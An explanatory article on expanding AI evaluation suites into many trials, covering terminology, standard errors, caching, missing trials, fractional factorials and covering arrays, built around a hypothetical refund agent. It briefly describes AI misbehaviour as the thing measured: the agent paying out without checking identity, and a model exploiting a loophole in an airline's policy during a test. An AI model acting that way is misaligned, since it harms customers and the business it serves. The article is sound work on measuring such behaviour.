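# Expanding AI evaluation suites into many trials: combinations, repetitions and statistical precision

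## Scenarios, policies, transformations and trials

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests for an AI system. Each test gives the system an input, which may be one question or a long job with tools, and applies a grading rule to the result. Developers use suites to measure what a system can do, how often it misbehaves, and whether a new version is worse than the last. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a system can pass a test once and fail it the next time. A small change in wording can also change the result. Evaluators therefore run each test several times, in several wordings, on every system they want to compare. They write the plan as a short configuration, which software expands into hundreds or thousands of runs.

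Suppose a company has built a customer-support agent, a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The company worries that the agent sometimes pays out before it has checked who is asking. It writes 12 test conversations in which a customer wants money back. It has 4 versions of the agent to choose from (two models, each with a long and a short set of instructions), it wants every conversation in 5 wordings, and it decides to run everything 10 times:

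```yaml
scenarios: [refund_01, refund_02, ..., refund_12]
policies: [A, B, C, D]
transformations: [original, paraphrase, translation, reordered, misspelled]
repetitions: 10
```

That makes 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations and 2,400 runs. The company wants to know how often each version skips the identity check and, if version A skips it less often than version B, whether A is really safer or the difference is due to chance.

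Real suites have a similar structure. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that generates tests of a chosen behaviour from a short "seed" configuration. For the published results, the researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 simulated interactions for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 interactions in total.

### The terms

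A scenario is one task or situation that the evaluator puts to the system under test. Each of the company's 12 conversations is a scenario.

A policy is the system under test in one fixed setup: the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user writes), its tools and its settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. So a change to any part of the setup makes a new policy. If policies A and D differ in both model and instructions, a gap between their results does not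 show which of the two is responsible.

A transformation is a systematic change to a scenario, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a reordering of options. The company counts the unchanged original as one of its five transformations. Five changes plus the original would make six versions of each conversation and 288 combinations. Gupta and colleagues also count the original. In one experiment, they altered each of ten base scenarios four times, which gave them 50 tests.

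Statisticians call anything the suite varies a factor, and the values it takes are the factor's levels. The company's suite has three factors: scenario with 12 levels, policy with 4 and transformation with 5. A combination of one level from each factor is called a cell, for example the third conversation, put to policy B, in translation, and the suite has 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 cells.

A trial is one execution of one cell, from a fresh start to a graded outcome. It yields one outcome even if the agent calls its model dozens of times. The fresh start matters because agents can change the environment they are tested in. If the first trial leaves a refund in the order database, the second trial is a different test. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent announced a booking.

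A repetition is another trial of the same cell with nothing changed on purpose. R is the number of trials per cell, here 10.

### Other words for the same things

Hardly any tool or paper uses exactly these words, and the same word often means different things in different places.

| Term | Number in the example | Other words in use |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 12 | item, question, problem, task, test case, case, sample, example |
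| Policy | 4 | agent, target, system under test |
| Transformation | 5 | perturbation, variant |
| Cell | 240 | combination, condition |
| Trial | 2,400 | run, rollout, attempt, execution |
| Repetitions per cell (R) | 10 | epochs, repeats, resamples |

Evaluation tools use different terms for scenarios and repetitions. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its documentation page *Tasks* calls a scenario a "sample" and repetitions "epochs", although in machine learning an epoch ordinarily means one pass through the training data. A "task" in Inspect comprises a dataset, a solving method and a scorer, whereas Anthropic's engineers use the word for a single scenario. Meridian Labs' *Evaluation*, the guide to a version of Bloom that runs on Inspect, keeps the word "scenario" and describes running several epochs of each. It also describes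 running a "grid" of models and settings, which UK AISI elsewhere calls a matrix sweep. Among commercial tools, Pydantic's *Multi-Run Evaluation* uses "case" and a "repeat" parameter, and Arize's documentation for its Phoenix software uses "examples" and "repetitions".

"Run" can mean one trial or all 2,400 of them. The International Network uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations of a model and "trial" for a single attempt at one item. "Attempt" is also ambiguous, because some Inspect agents have an "attempts" setting that controls how many tries the agent gets within one trial. This setting is part of the policy, so raising it from 3 to 5 changes the system under test without adding repetitions.

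"Policy" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings. The sense used here comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever determines an agent's next action. Researchers who test agents still use it this way. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), they "execute the policy n times" on each task. Elsewhere, a policy is a written rule that the system must obey. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting a "policy conformance rate", which is how well the agent follows the rules. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking test, and Inspect has an "approval policy" that governs an agent's tool calls. The four versions of the company's agent are policies in the first sense, and its refund rule is a policy in the second.

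### A rate and its standard error

The grader scores each trial 1 if the agent paid out without the identity check and 0 if it did not. The rate is the mean of these scores. If 300 of policy A's 600 trials score 1, its rate is 300/600, or 50%.

Some graders give a finer score, so evaluators have to choose a cut-off. In Bloom, a judge model scores each interaction from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Gupta and colleagues report the share of interactions scoring 7 or more as the "elicitation rate". A different cut-off could give a different rate from the same transcripts.

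Because every cell has ten trials, the mean over policy A's 600 trials equals the mean of its 60 cell rates. The two can differ if some trials crash and drop out, because cells with more remaining trials then count more in the mean over trials.

Meridian Labs' software averages repetitions by default, but it can also take their maximum, which for a 0/1 outcome records whether the behaviour appeared at least once. Anthropic's engineers discuss the chance that an agent succeeds in every trial, which is about 42% for three trials if the success rate per trial is 75%. The maximum and the chance of succeeding every time are both useful, but they measure different things from the mean, and they change with the number of repetitions, R, while the expected value of the mean does not.

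The observed rate is an estimate. Behind it stands a true rate p, the figure on which the mean would settle if the company could go on running trials for ever. The standard error is the typical distance between the two that chance alone produces. For independent trials it follows in a few steps. One trial equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so n of them have a total with variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

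SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, evaluators use the observed rate in its place. p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, where the system always does the same thing. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in their graded scores when they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied a good deal between repetitions for scenarios with middling averages, but little for scenarios with averages near either end of the scale.

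Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula and urges evaluators to print the standard error beside every score. He complains that the industry tends to put the highest number in bold without testing whether the lead is statistically significant. The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repeated studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value.

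With 10 trials and a true rate of 50%, a single cell has a standard error of √(0.25/10) ≈ 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. If a company sees 5 unchecked refunds in 10 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%. A cell with a true rate of 50% will show two or fewer, or eight or more, about 11% of the time. If all 240 cells had that true rate, around 26 of them would still look strikingly good or bad by chance. The formula also fails when the count is 0 or 10 out of 10, because it gives a standard error of zero. Evaluators have better intervals for small counts.

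For one policy, 12 scenarios, 5 transformations and 10 repetitions make 600 trials. At the same true rate, the standard error of the pooled result is √(0.25/600) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points, and the interval runs from 46% to 54%. Sixty times as many trials cut the error only by a factor of almost eight, because precision grows with the square root of n. When comparing two policies, Miller's simplest formula gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here that is 2.9 points, so an observed gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

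These last figures hold only if all 600 trials are independent, and they are not, because they come from just 12 conversations with 50 trials each. If the customer in one conversation quotes an order number, and policy A nearly always takes that as proof of identity, most of that conversation's 50 trials will score 1, and trials after the first few will add almost nothing. In the extreme case, where the conversation always determines the outcome, 600 trials tell us no more about how policy A behaves in general than 12 would, and the standard error is 14 points instead of 2. Miller measured a milder version of this effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths questions that each appear in several languages, for a total of 2,500. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 were treated as independent, and 1.62 after allowing for the grouping.

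How much this matters depends on the target, the quantity the company wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If the company cares only about these 12 conversations in these 5 wordings, 2 points is a fair measure of the uncertainty, though probably slightly too large, provided that the trials aren't related in some other way. But the company presumably cares about next month's customers. For that purpose, the 12 conversations are a small sample, and 2 points greatly understates the uncertainty.

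### Which cells to run, and how often

The figure of 2,400 comes from deciding which combinations to run and, separately, how often to run each. The International Network's guidance also covers these decisions separately, with advice on the number of test items and on the number of trials per item.

An evaluator who runs each cell only once cannot tell the effect of a transformation from luck. Suppose policy A passes the original conversation and fails the paraphrase. If the true pass rate is 50% for both, two single trials will disagree half the time, so the paraphrase may have had no effect. Evaluators may be tempted to run only one trial because evaluation software often treats a language model as if it gave one fixed answer to each input, a practice that *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticizes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)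 measures the variation between trials. It defines "outcome consistency" as whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing on repeated attempts at the same task, which cannot be observed with R = 1.

Extra repetitions don't help with combinations that nobody ran. For example, a thousand trials of the English conversations don't show what policy A does when a customer writes in French.

The same 2,400 trials could cover 120 conversations instead of 12, with the 4 policies and 5 transformations unchanged and one trial per cell. The company could no longer estimate a usable rate for any single cell, but it would test each policy on ten times as many kinds of customer.

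## How a configuration expands into a list of trials

Evaluation software turns the company's short configuration into 2,400 trials by forming the Cartesian product of the three factors, which is the list of every combination that takes one level from each. It then repeats each combination ten times. In pseudocode, the whole job looks like this:

```
trials = []
for scenario, policy, transformation in product(scenarios, policies, transformations):
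    if not valid(scenario, policy, transformation):
        record_as_dropped(scenario, policy, transformation)
        continue
    for repetition in 1..10:
        id   = (scenario, policy, transformation, repetition)
        seed = hash(suite_seed, scenario, transformation, repetition)
        trials.add(id, seed)

shuffle(trials)                                  # the queue
for trial in trials:
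    environment = new_environment(trial.seed)
    transcript  = run(trial, environment)
    save(trial.id, transcript, grade(transcript))

cell_rate   = mean score over the repetitions of a cell
policy_rate = mean of the policy's cell rates
```

The number of cells is the product of the factor sizes. A fifth policy would add 60 cells and 600 trials. A new factor with three levels, such as a calm, rushed or angry customer, would triple the suite to 720 cells and 7,200 trials, and a second such factor would bring it to 21,600 trials. Evaluators with many factors therefore often run only some of the cells.

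The software should drop combinations that make no sense and record which ones it dropped. The company's "reordered" wording changes the order in which the customer gives purchase details. If the customer gives only one detail in 4 of the 12 conversations, there is nothing to reorder in 4 × 4 = 16 cells. Dropping these leaves 224 cells and 2,240 trials.

The identifier lets an evaluator stop and resume. According to UK AISI, an evaluator running what Inspect calls an "eval set" can repeat the original command, perhaps with an extra model or more repetitions, and Inspect runs only the missing work. Inspect needs a stable identifier for each scenario to match old results to new trials. If the evaluator supplies none, Inspect numbers the scenarios in order. Shuffling the file between runs can then match results to the wrong scenarios, because number 7 may now be a different conversation. Inspect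 does not reuse results when it detects its own shuffle command, but it has no such safeguard against other ways of shuffling.

The seed is a number that fixes the test software's random choices, such as the invented order numbers in the test database. In the pseudocode, it depends on the repetition but not on the policy, so all four versions of the agent are tested on the same ten databases and none gets an easier set by luck. This seed does not fix the model's replies. Some model providers accept a separate seed for these with each request, and an evaluator who sends the same one ten times risks getting ten copies of one reply.

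Shuffling the queue protects the comparison between policies. If the company ran all of policy A's trials in the morning and all of policy D's at night, and something changed at the model provider in between, the effect would look like a difference between A and D.

The last step, aggregation, can waste the repetitions. According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect first combines the repetitions of each scenario, by default into their mean, and then combines the scenarios. LM Evaluation Harness, another open-source tool, uses only the first repeat's score by default, a setting its *Scoring and Metrics* lists as "take_first". A company that asked for ten repeats and kept this default would run 2,400 trials but get the precision of 240.

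### Crossed, nested and sampled factors

Two factors are crossed if every level of one is paired with every level of the other. The company's policies and scenarios are crossed because all four versions are tested on the same 12 conversations, so an unusually hard conversation is part of every version's test.

A factor is nested if its levels exist only within certain levels of another factor. Once the company has dropped the 16 empty cells, reordering exists only within eight of the conversations, and simple averages become misleading. Suppose policy A skips the identity check in 80% of trials on the four short conversations and in 35% on the other eight, and reordering has no effect. The original wording averages 50% over all 12 conversations, while the reordered wording averages 35% over the eight where it exists. The apparent 15-point improvement comes entirely from the missing conversations.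 The company should compare the two wordings on the eight conversations that have both.

A factor is sampled if the evaluator draws its levels at random from a larger set. The company could draw its 12 conversations from 3,000 refund requests in last year's records. Promptfoo's *Reference* describes one setting in an open-source testing tool that runs a random sample of the tests and another that fixes the seed so that later runs use the same sample. CPS Test Lab's *Variation Points* describes a similar method for numerical settings, in which the software draws a chosen number of values from a normal distribution.

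A random draw supports a claim about all 3,000 requests, with an error that the company can calculate. No number of repetitions would support that claim if an engineer had picked the twelve conversations because they seemed interesting. The company doesn't need to treat the five wordings as a sample, because it chose them out of interest in those five specifically.

### How current tools expand a configuration

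Promptfoo's *Configuration* describes a tool that runs every prompt on every "provider", usually a model, with every test. If a test contains lists, the tool also runs every combination of their entries. In the documented example, three languages and three inputs make nine versions of one test, so running it on two models takes 18 calls.

In this format, the company's long and short instructions become two prompts, and its two models become two providers. A single test with a list of 12 conversations and a list of five wordings expands to 60 test cases, which makes 2 × 2 × 60 = 240 combinations. The number of repeats defaults to 1, so the company has to set it to 10. To leave out the empty reorderings, it can write two tests, one with eight conversations in five wordings and one with four conversations in four wordings. Promptfoo also lets the company choose which prompts and providers each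 test runs with, which is useful if one model can't handle a certain kind of input.

Inspect multiplies tasks by models, and within each task it multiplies scenarios by repetitions. The company could write one task for each of the ten pairings of wording and instructions and run them on two models with 12 scenarios and 10 repetitions, for a total of 10 × 2 × 12 × 10 = 2,400 trials. Meridian Labs shows how to build such a grid in Python with a function that forms the Cartesian product of the lists. The company could instead put all 60 texts into one task as separate scenarios. It would need to record which conversation each text came from, because any later analysis has to group the results that belong together.

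In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect summarizes the same five repetitions both as their mean and as "pass_at_5", an estimate of the chance of at least one success in five attempts. An evaluator can therefore get both figures from one run of the suite.

With Bloom, a model writes the scenarios. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Behaviors*, the evaluator asks for five scenarios with two variations of each, which makes 15 tests: the five originals and their ten variations. One variation is "emotional pressure", and the model writes a new version of it for each scenario. The variations are therefore nested within scenarios, and the pressure may be much stronger in one scenario than in another.

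Gupta and colleagues explain that a second run of the same Bloom configuration can produce different scenarios, and that the model that plays the user adapts to the tested model's replies. A second run can therefore help estimate a general rate, but it doesn't show how consistently a model behaves in one particular cell. Generating a new set of conversations for each of the company's four policies would also be a mistake, because scenarios would be nested within policies and version A might look safer only because it got easier customers. Meridian Labs' version has separate commands for writing the scenarios and for running them, so the company can write one set, check it and use it for all four policies. Gupta and colleagues also offer a fixed mode for cases that need identical wording every time, but it is limited to one question and one reply.

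Microsoft's ASSERT also uses a model to write tests, but gives the evaluator more control over the factors. It divides a behaviour into categories, 25 by default, and crosses them with "dimensions" such as the type of patient who is asking a health assistant for help. If the evaluator names a dimension without listing its levels, a model generates three. Two such dimensions make 25 × 3 × 3 = 225 combinations. The default sample size is 100 prompts, so an evaluator who wants every combination has to raise it. ASSERT rejects duplicate names and any dimension with only one level. Its reference page lists no setting for repeated runs of the tested system. The setting called "n" belongs to the judging stage, and raising it doesn't run the tested system again.

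### What makes a repetition a real one

Ten trials of a cell count as ten independent observations only if each trial starts fresh, the model generates a new reply each time, and nothing passes from one trial to another.

When trials run in parallel, resetting a shared database between them no longer works, because one agent may refund an order while another is looking it up. Each trial needs its own copy of the database, and tools often leave the evaluator to set this up. Promptfoo lets evaluators run their own code before and after each test, and its example opens a new session on the server beforehand and deletes it afterwards. It can also store one test's output for use in a later test, which is useful for building long conversations but makes the later result depend on the earlier one.

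Caches cause a less visible problem, because they store a model's replies and reuse them when the same request comes again. Suppose policy A skips the identity check in 30% of trials on a certain conversation, and the company runs ten trials. The first trial calls the model, and the other nine reuse its replies from the cache. If the agent skips the check the first time, the company sees 10 skips out of 10, and otherwise it sees 0 out of 10. In both cases the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval looks exact. The real standard error is that of a single trial, √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46, or 46 percentage points.

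Using a better formula, such as Wilson's interval, which is common for small counts, doesn't help. Wilson's interval runs from 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10 and from 0% to 28% for 0 out of 10, so it misses the true rate of 30% every time.

Over the whole suite, the problem is harder to notice because the rates look normal. Policy A would appear to have 600 trials but really have 60. If every cell had a true rate of 50%, the company would calculate a standard error of 2 points when the correct figure is 6.5. It would then find a "significant" difference between two equally safe versions in about half of such evaluations, instead of one in twenty.

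The main evaluation tools guard against this. UK AISI's *Caching* explains that Inspect reuses a reply only if the model, messages, settings, tools and repetition number are all the same. Each repetition therefore gets its own reply, unless the evaluator removes the last condition with `per_epoch=False`. Promptfoo's *Caching* describes a similar separation between repetitions. However, Promptfoo's cache is on by default and lasts 14 days, so an evaluator who reruns the same suite the next day can get the same 2,400 results back and mistake them for a successful replication. Promptfoo advises turning the cache off to get fresh replies.

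Strands Agents' *Result Caching* describes a different kind of cache, which stores whole results under the name of the test case and does not run the agent again if it finds that name. If the company gave the original and the paraphrase the same name, the paraphrase would receive the original's result. CoreWeave's *Response caching* describes a cache outside the evaluation tool, in a proxy server that passes requests to the model provider. It returns the stored response to any identical request, and CoreWeave names evaluation suites as one use for it. This cache is off by default, but if someone has turned it on, ten repetitions can all receive the same response even if the evaluation tool keeps them separate.

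A cache can also copy only part of an agent's trial. The first request is the same every time, so the cache returns the same first move. If the order system then returns something that changes, such as the current time, the next request won't match the cache and the model will write a new reply. The ten transcripts will then differ even though they share the same opening decision. Before relying on the results, the company should check whether the opening messages of its repetitions are identical word for word.

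A cache is still useful when the company improves its grading rule, because it can regrade the stored replies without paying for new ones. The "prompt caching" that model providers offer is harmless here, because it only avoids reprocessing the input, and the model still writes a new reply.

### Crashed and timed-out trials

Some of the 2,400 trials will probably not finish. Suppose 60 of policy A's 600 time out, and the agent skipped the identity check in 270 of the other 540. The company's figure for policy A depends on what it does with the 60:

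| Treatment of the 60 trials | Rate of unchecked refunds |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 270/540 = 50% |
| Score them 0 (no unchecked refund) | 270/600 = 45% |
| Score them 1 (unchecked refund) | 330/600 = 55% |
| Run them again until they finish | about 50% |

The right choice depends on why the trials failed. If the provider's servers went down for ten minutes, the failure had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, and the company can drop those trials or run them again. But if the identity check uses a slow database, and all 60 trials timed out during the check, the agent was behaving properly in those trials and the true rate is 45%. Dropping them removes only good behaviour from the sample. Running them again has the same effect, since each new attempt gives the agent another chance to skip the slow check and finish in time.

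UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about this kind of bias. If certain inputs trigger a bug and Inspect keeps retrying them, those inputs get more chances to succeed than the others. Inspect records errors so that evaluators can check afterwards whether the retried trials gave different results from the rest, as UK AISI advises. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, but an evaluator can set it to tolerate a certain number or percentage of errors. Inspect can also grade whatever an agent had done before crashing. Retrying may not help if a few trials always hang, because after the evaluator kills the process, the retry starts the same trials and they hang again.

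Scoring every missing result as 0 is reasonable in a test of ability, where 0 means failure. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* says that Inspect scores both wrong and empty answers as 0 by default. In the refund suite, 0 means that the agent did nothing wrong, so the same rule would make a version that often returned nothing look very safe.

Solace's *Experiments*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, describes a summary of how consistently an agent passes. The summary counts a trial as failed if the agent reported an error, the judge could not grade the trial or the result never arrived. This prevents a crashing agent from looking reliable, but problems at the judge's provider can make a consistent agent look inconsistent.

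The content of a test can also affect which results are missing. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* describes a test in which a judge model grades an agent's answers to harmful requests. A content filter sometimes blocks the request to the judge, and DataRobot marks those trials as inconclusive instead of scoring them 0. This is fair to the agent, but the remaining trials may contain fewer of the most extreme requests.

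Missing repetitions are easy to overlook in a summary. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* explains that Inspect leaves ungraded repetitions out of a scenario's average and counts coverage after averaging. A scenario with one graded trial out of ten therefore still counts as covered.

Evaluators should never rerun only the trials with bad results and replace those results with the new ones. Promptfoo can rerun just the tests that failed, which is useful for finding a bug. But if the company reran only the trials where policy A gave an unchecked refund and replaced the old results, a true rate of 50% would be measured as about 25%.

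The company should choose its rule before it sees the results, and report how many trials are missing for each policy. It can also give the range from the table. Whatever the 60 missing trials would have shown, policy A's rate over all 600 lies between 45% and 55%. If another version scored 52%, the company could not tell which of the two was safer.

### Duplicate cells

A transformation sometimes leaves its input unchanged. A program that adds misspellings may find no words it can misspell, or a translation may fail and return the English text. The suite then contains the same cell twice under two names. If the company had kept the 16 cells with nothing to reorder, and reordering raised the rate by 15 points in the other eight conversations, the average rise over all 12 would be only 10 points.

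To find such duplicates, the company has to compare the final text that each policy receives, not the names of the cells. It can leave the duplicates out of its averages and still use them to see how much results vary by chance, since any gap between two identical cells comes from chance alone. With ten trials each and a true rate of 50%, the standard error of that gap is 22 percentage points.

Near-copies are more common when a model writes the scenarios. Some are deliberate, such as Bloom's "noise" variations, which change only a small detail like the customer's name. Five scenarios with one noise variation each make ten tests but describe only five situations. Other near-copies are accidental. If the company asked a model for 120 conversations and 40 turned out to be the same story about a lost parcel, that story would have a third of the weight in the average, however rare lost parcels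 are among real customers.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model could spot this kind of repetition. They generated six suites of 50 conversations with different amounts of variety and asked a judge model to rate the diversity of each suite. The ratings matched the real differences well, though all six suites concerned a single behaviour, going along with a user's delusions. In another experiment, they had models write 100 political questions and found that the political slant depended strongly on which model wrote them. A set can therefore reflect the habits of the model that wrote it even if it contains no near-copies. To check for that, the company would have to compare the generated conversations with real ones from its records.

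## Covering the combinations without running them all

The company may want to use its 240 cells to find any combination in which the agent pays out without checking who is asking, so that an engineer can fix it before release. Or it may want to estimate a number, such as how often the agent skips the check under policy A on average, or how much a paraphrase raises that rate. These goals need different designs, because a search should start with the cells most likely to fail, and those cells give a misleading average. If the company ran only the 24 cells in which earlier versions had done worst and measured a failure rate of 60%, it would have no reason to expect 60% in the other 216.

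### Full and fractional factorials

The company's 240 cells form a full factorial design, which includes every combination. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) starts from the simplest kind, in which each of k factors has two versions, giving 2^k cells.

When everything varies at once, each trial counts towards several comparisons. The 2,400 trials include 600 for each policy and 480 for each wording. Separate experiments on policies and wordings would need 4,800 trials to include as many for each. Daniel made the same point about industrial experiments at the Third Berkeley Symposium, a statistics conference. If engineers need 64 runs to measure one factor, half at each of its two levels, they can vary other factors over the same runs without losing precision. Their result then holds under more conditions.

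A full factorial also shows interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A fractional factorial runs only a chosen subset of the cells and loses some of this information.

Suppose the company splits its policies into two factors, model (old or new) and instructions (short or long), and adds wording (original or paraphrase). That makes eight cells, and the company wants to run four. The standard method codes the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1 and keeps the cells in which the code for wording equals the product of the other two codes:

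| Model | Instructions | Wording | True rate of unchecked refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| old (−1) | short (−1) | paraphrase (+1) | 50% |
| new (+1) | short (−1) | original (−1) | 30% |
| old (−1) | long (+1) | original (−1) | 30% |
| new (+1) | long (+1) | paraphrase (+1) | 50% |

The half looks well balanced, since every level of each factor appears once with every level of the others. Suppose that wording has no effect, but the old model does better with long instructions and the new model with short ones. This produces the rates in the last column. The two paraphrase cells average 50% and the two original cells 30%, so the company wrongly concludes that paraphrasing raises the rate by 20 points, and running more trials per cell would not correct the error.

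This design confounds the effect of wording with the interaction between model and instructions, which means that no analysis of these four cells can separate them. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the estimated effect of the third factor as c3 + c12, where c3 is that factor's main effect (its average effect over all levels of the others) and c12 is the interaction of the first two. The estimate is close to c3 only if c12 is small, an assumption that statisticians call sparsity of effects. The design also confounds the effect of the model with the interaction of instructions and wording, and the effect of instructions with the interaction of model and wording.

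The company can correct the estimate by running the other four cells. In those cells, the original wording averages 50% and the paraphrase 30%, so the apparent effect is −20 points, or c3 − c12 in the handbook's notation. Averaging the estimates from the two halves cancels the interaction and leaves the true effect of zero. NIST describes running the second half as a way to separate effects that an experimenter becomes interested in later.

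Running only a fraction of the cells does less harm when there are more factors. Six factors with two levels each make 64 cells. A typical quarter fraction runs 16 of them and confounds main effects only with interactions of three or more factors, but some two-factor interactions remain confounded with each other. An evaluator who suspects that a prompt tuned for one model hurts another should therefore choose a fraction that doesn't confound this interaction with any other effect of interest.

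### Covering arrays

Software testers usually want to find faults, so they use covering arrays. A covering array is a list of cells in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, it covers all pairs. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a word processor with five font settings, which have 72 combinations. Nine tests cover every pair.

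The company can build a covering array with a single rule. Number the conversations s = 0 to 11, the wordings t = 0 to 4 and the policies A to D as 0 to 3. Then run each conversation in each wording on just one policy, number (s + t) mod 4, which is the remainder after dividing s + t by 4:

| Conversations | Original | Paraphrase | Translation | Reordered | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | A | B | C | D | A |
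| 2, 6, 10 | B | C | D | A | B |
| 3, 7, 11 | C | D | A | B | C |
| 4, 8, 12 | D | A | B | C | D |

This design takes 60 cells instead of 240, or 600 trials instead of 2,400 at ten trials per cell. Each conversation appears once in each wording, which covers all 60 pairs of conversation and wording. Each conversation's row contains all four policies, which covers the 48 pairs of conversation and policy, and each wording's column also contains all four, which covers the 20 pairs of wording and policy. No shorter list would cover every pair, because each cell contains only one of the 60 pairs of conversation and wording.

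The saving grows quickly with more factors. If the company added the customer's mood and a second three-level factor, the full factorial would have 2,160 cells, but 60 cells could still cover every pair. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives a more extreme example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. The device has 10^20 combinations, yet one tool covers all pairs in 180 tests. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs would take perhaps 20,000 tests.

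The 60 cells test only a quarter of the 240 three-way combinations. If policy B alone fails on the translated version of conversation 7, the company will miss the failure, because the table pairs that version with policy A. With only three factors, testing every three-way combination means running the full factorial.

When a cell fails, the company still has to find out why. If policy A fails on conversation 7 in translation, the cause could be the conversation alone, the policy's handling of translated text, or all three factors together. A few extra runs that change one factor at a time would narrow down the cause.

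Deleting a combination that makes no sense can also remove a valid pair that no other test covers. Suppose conversation 1 has nothing to reorder. If the company deletes that cell, conversation 1 is never tested with policy D, because D appeared nowhere else in its row. The company can restore the pair by using D with the misspelled version instead. The same problem arises in Wu and colleagues' font example, where three of the nine tests turn on both superscript and subscript for the same character. They found that only 32% of the studies on generating such test lists dealt with constraints on which settings can be combined.

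A covering array is also a poor basis for comparing averages. In the table, policy A runs twice on conversations 1, 5 and 9 and once on each of the others. Suppose those three conversations are hard, and every policy has a rate of 90% on them and 30% on the other nine. The true average is then 45% for all four policies. But policy A averages 54% over its 15 cells, while B, C and D average 42%, so the company would see a 12-point gap between equally safe versions. Averaging within each conversation first would remove this gap, but the design would still confound policies with interactions between conversation and wording.

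### Random samples of cells

A random sample of cells avoids that bias. If the company draws 60 of the 240 cells at random, every cell has a one-in-four chance of being included, so on average the sample has the same mix of hard and easy cells as the full set. The mean of the sampled rates is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean over all 240. For comparing policies, drawing 15 of each policy's 60 cells at random is better because it prevents any policy from having only a few cells in the sample.

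Unbiased does not mean precise. If the true rates of a policy's N cells have standard deviation S and the company draws n of them, the choice of cells alone produces a standard error of

SE = (S / √n) × √(1 − n/N)

The second factor falls to zero when n = N, because every cell is then sampled. Suppose policy A has a rate of 90% in half of its 60 cells and 10% in the other half, so that S is about 40 points. With 15 cells the standard error is (40/√15) × √0.75, or about 9 points, not counting chance variation between trials. Random sampling is most useful when the company can't run a trial in every cell, as with the 2,160 cells of the larger suite.

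Random sampling leaves gaps in a search. Each pair of conversation and policy occurs in five of the 240 cells, and a random draw of 60 cells misses all five about 23% of the time. Each pair of conversation and wording occurs in four cells, and the draw misses all four 31% of the time. On average, a random draw leaves about 30 of the 128 pairs untested, whereas the covering array tests every pair.

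The company can get some of both advantages by randomly assigning the versions of the agent to the letters in the table. Every cell then has a one-in-four chance of being run, so each version's average is unbiased, and the list still covers every pair. In any one draw, some version still gets the hard conversations twice, but this error is now due to chance, and the design no longer favors a particular version.

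### Why testing pairs might be enough

The case for covering arrays is based on the observation that most faults in ordinary software need only a few conditions to trigger them. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Any test with both settings exposes the fault, whatever the other settings are. If every fault in a program needs at most t conditions, then a set of tests that covers every combination of settings for any t factors will trigger every fault, with a tiny fraction of the tests that exhaustive testing would need.

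Kuhn and colleagues tested the premise by analysing 329 error reports from a large data system under development at NASA and comparing them with earlier studies. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions to trigger it. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. In NASA's Remote Agent, software that planned a spacecraft's actions, testing pairs found over 80% of certain planning flaws but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

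Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the investigation, so testing pairs alone is a weak guarantee. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. NIST reports that no failure involving more than six factors has been found since the original studies.

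In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that the share of combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

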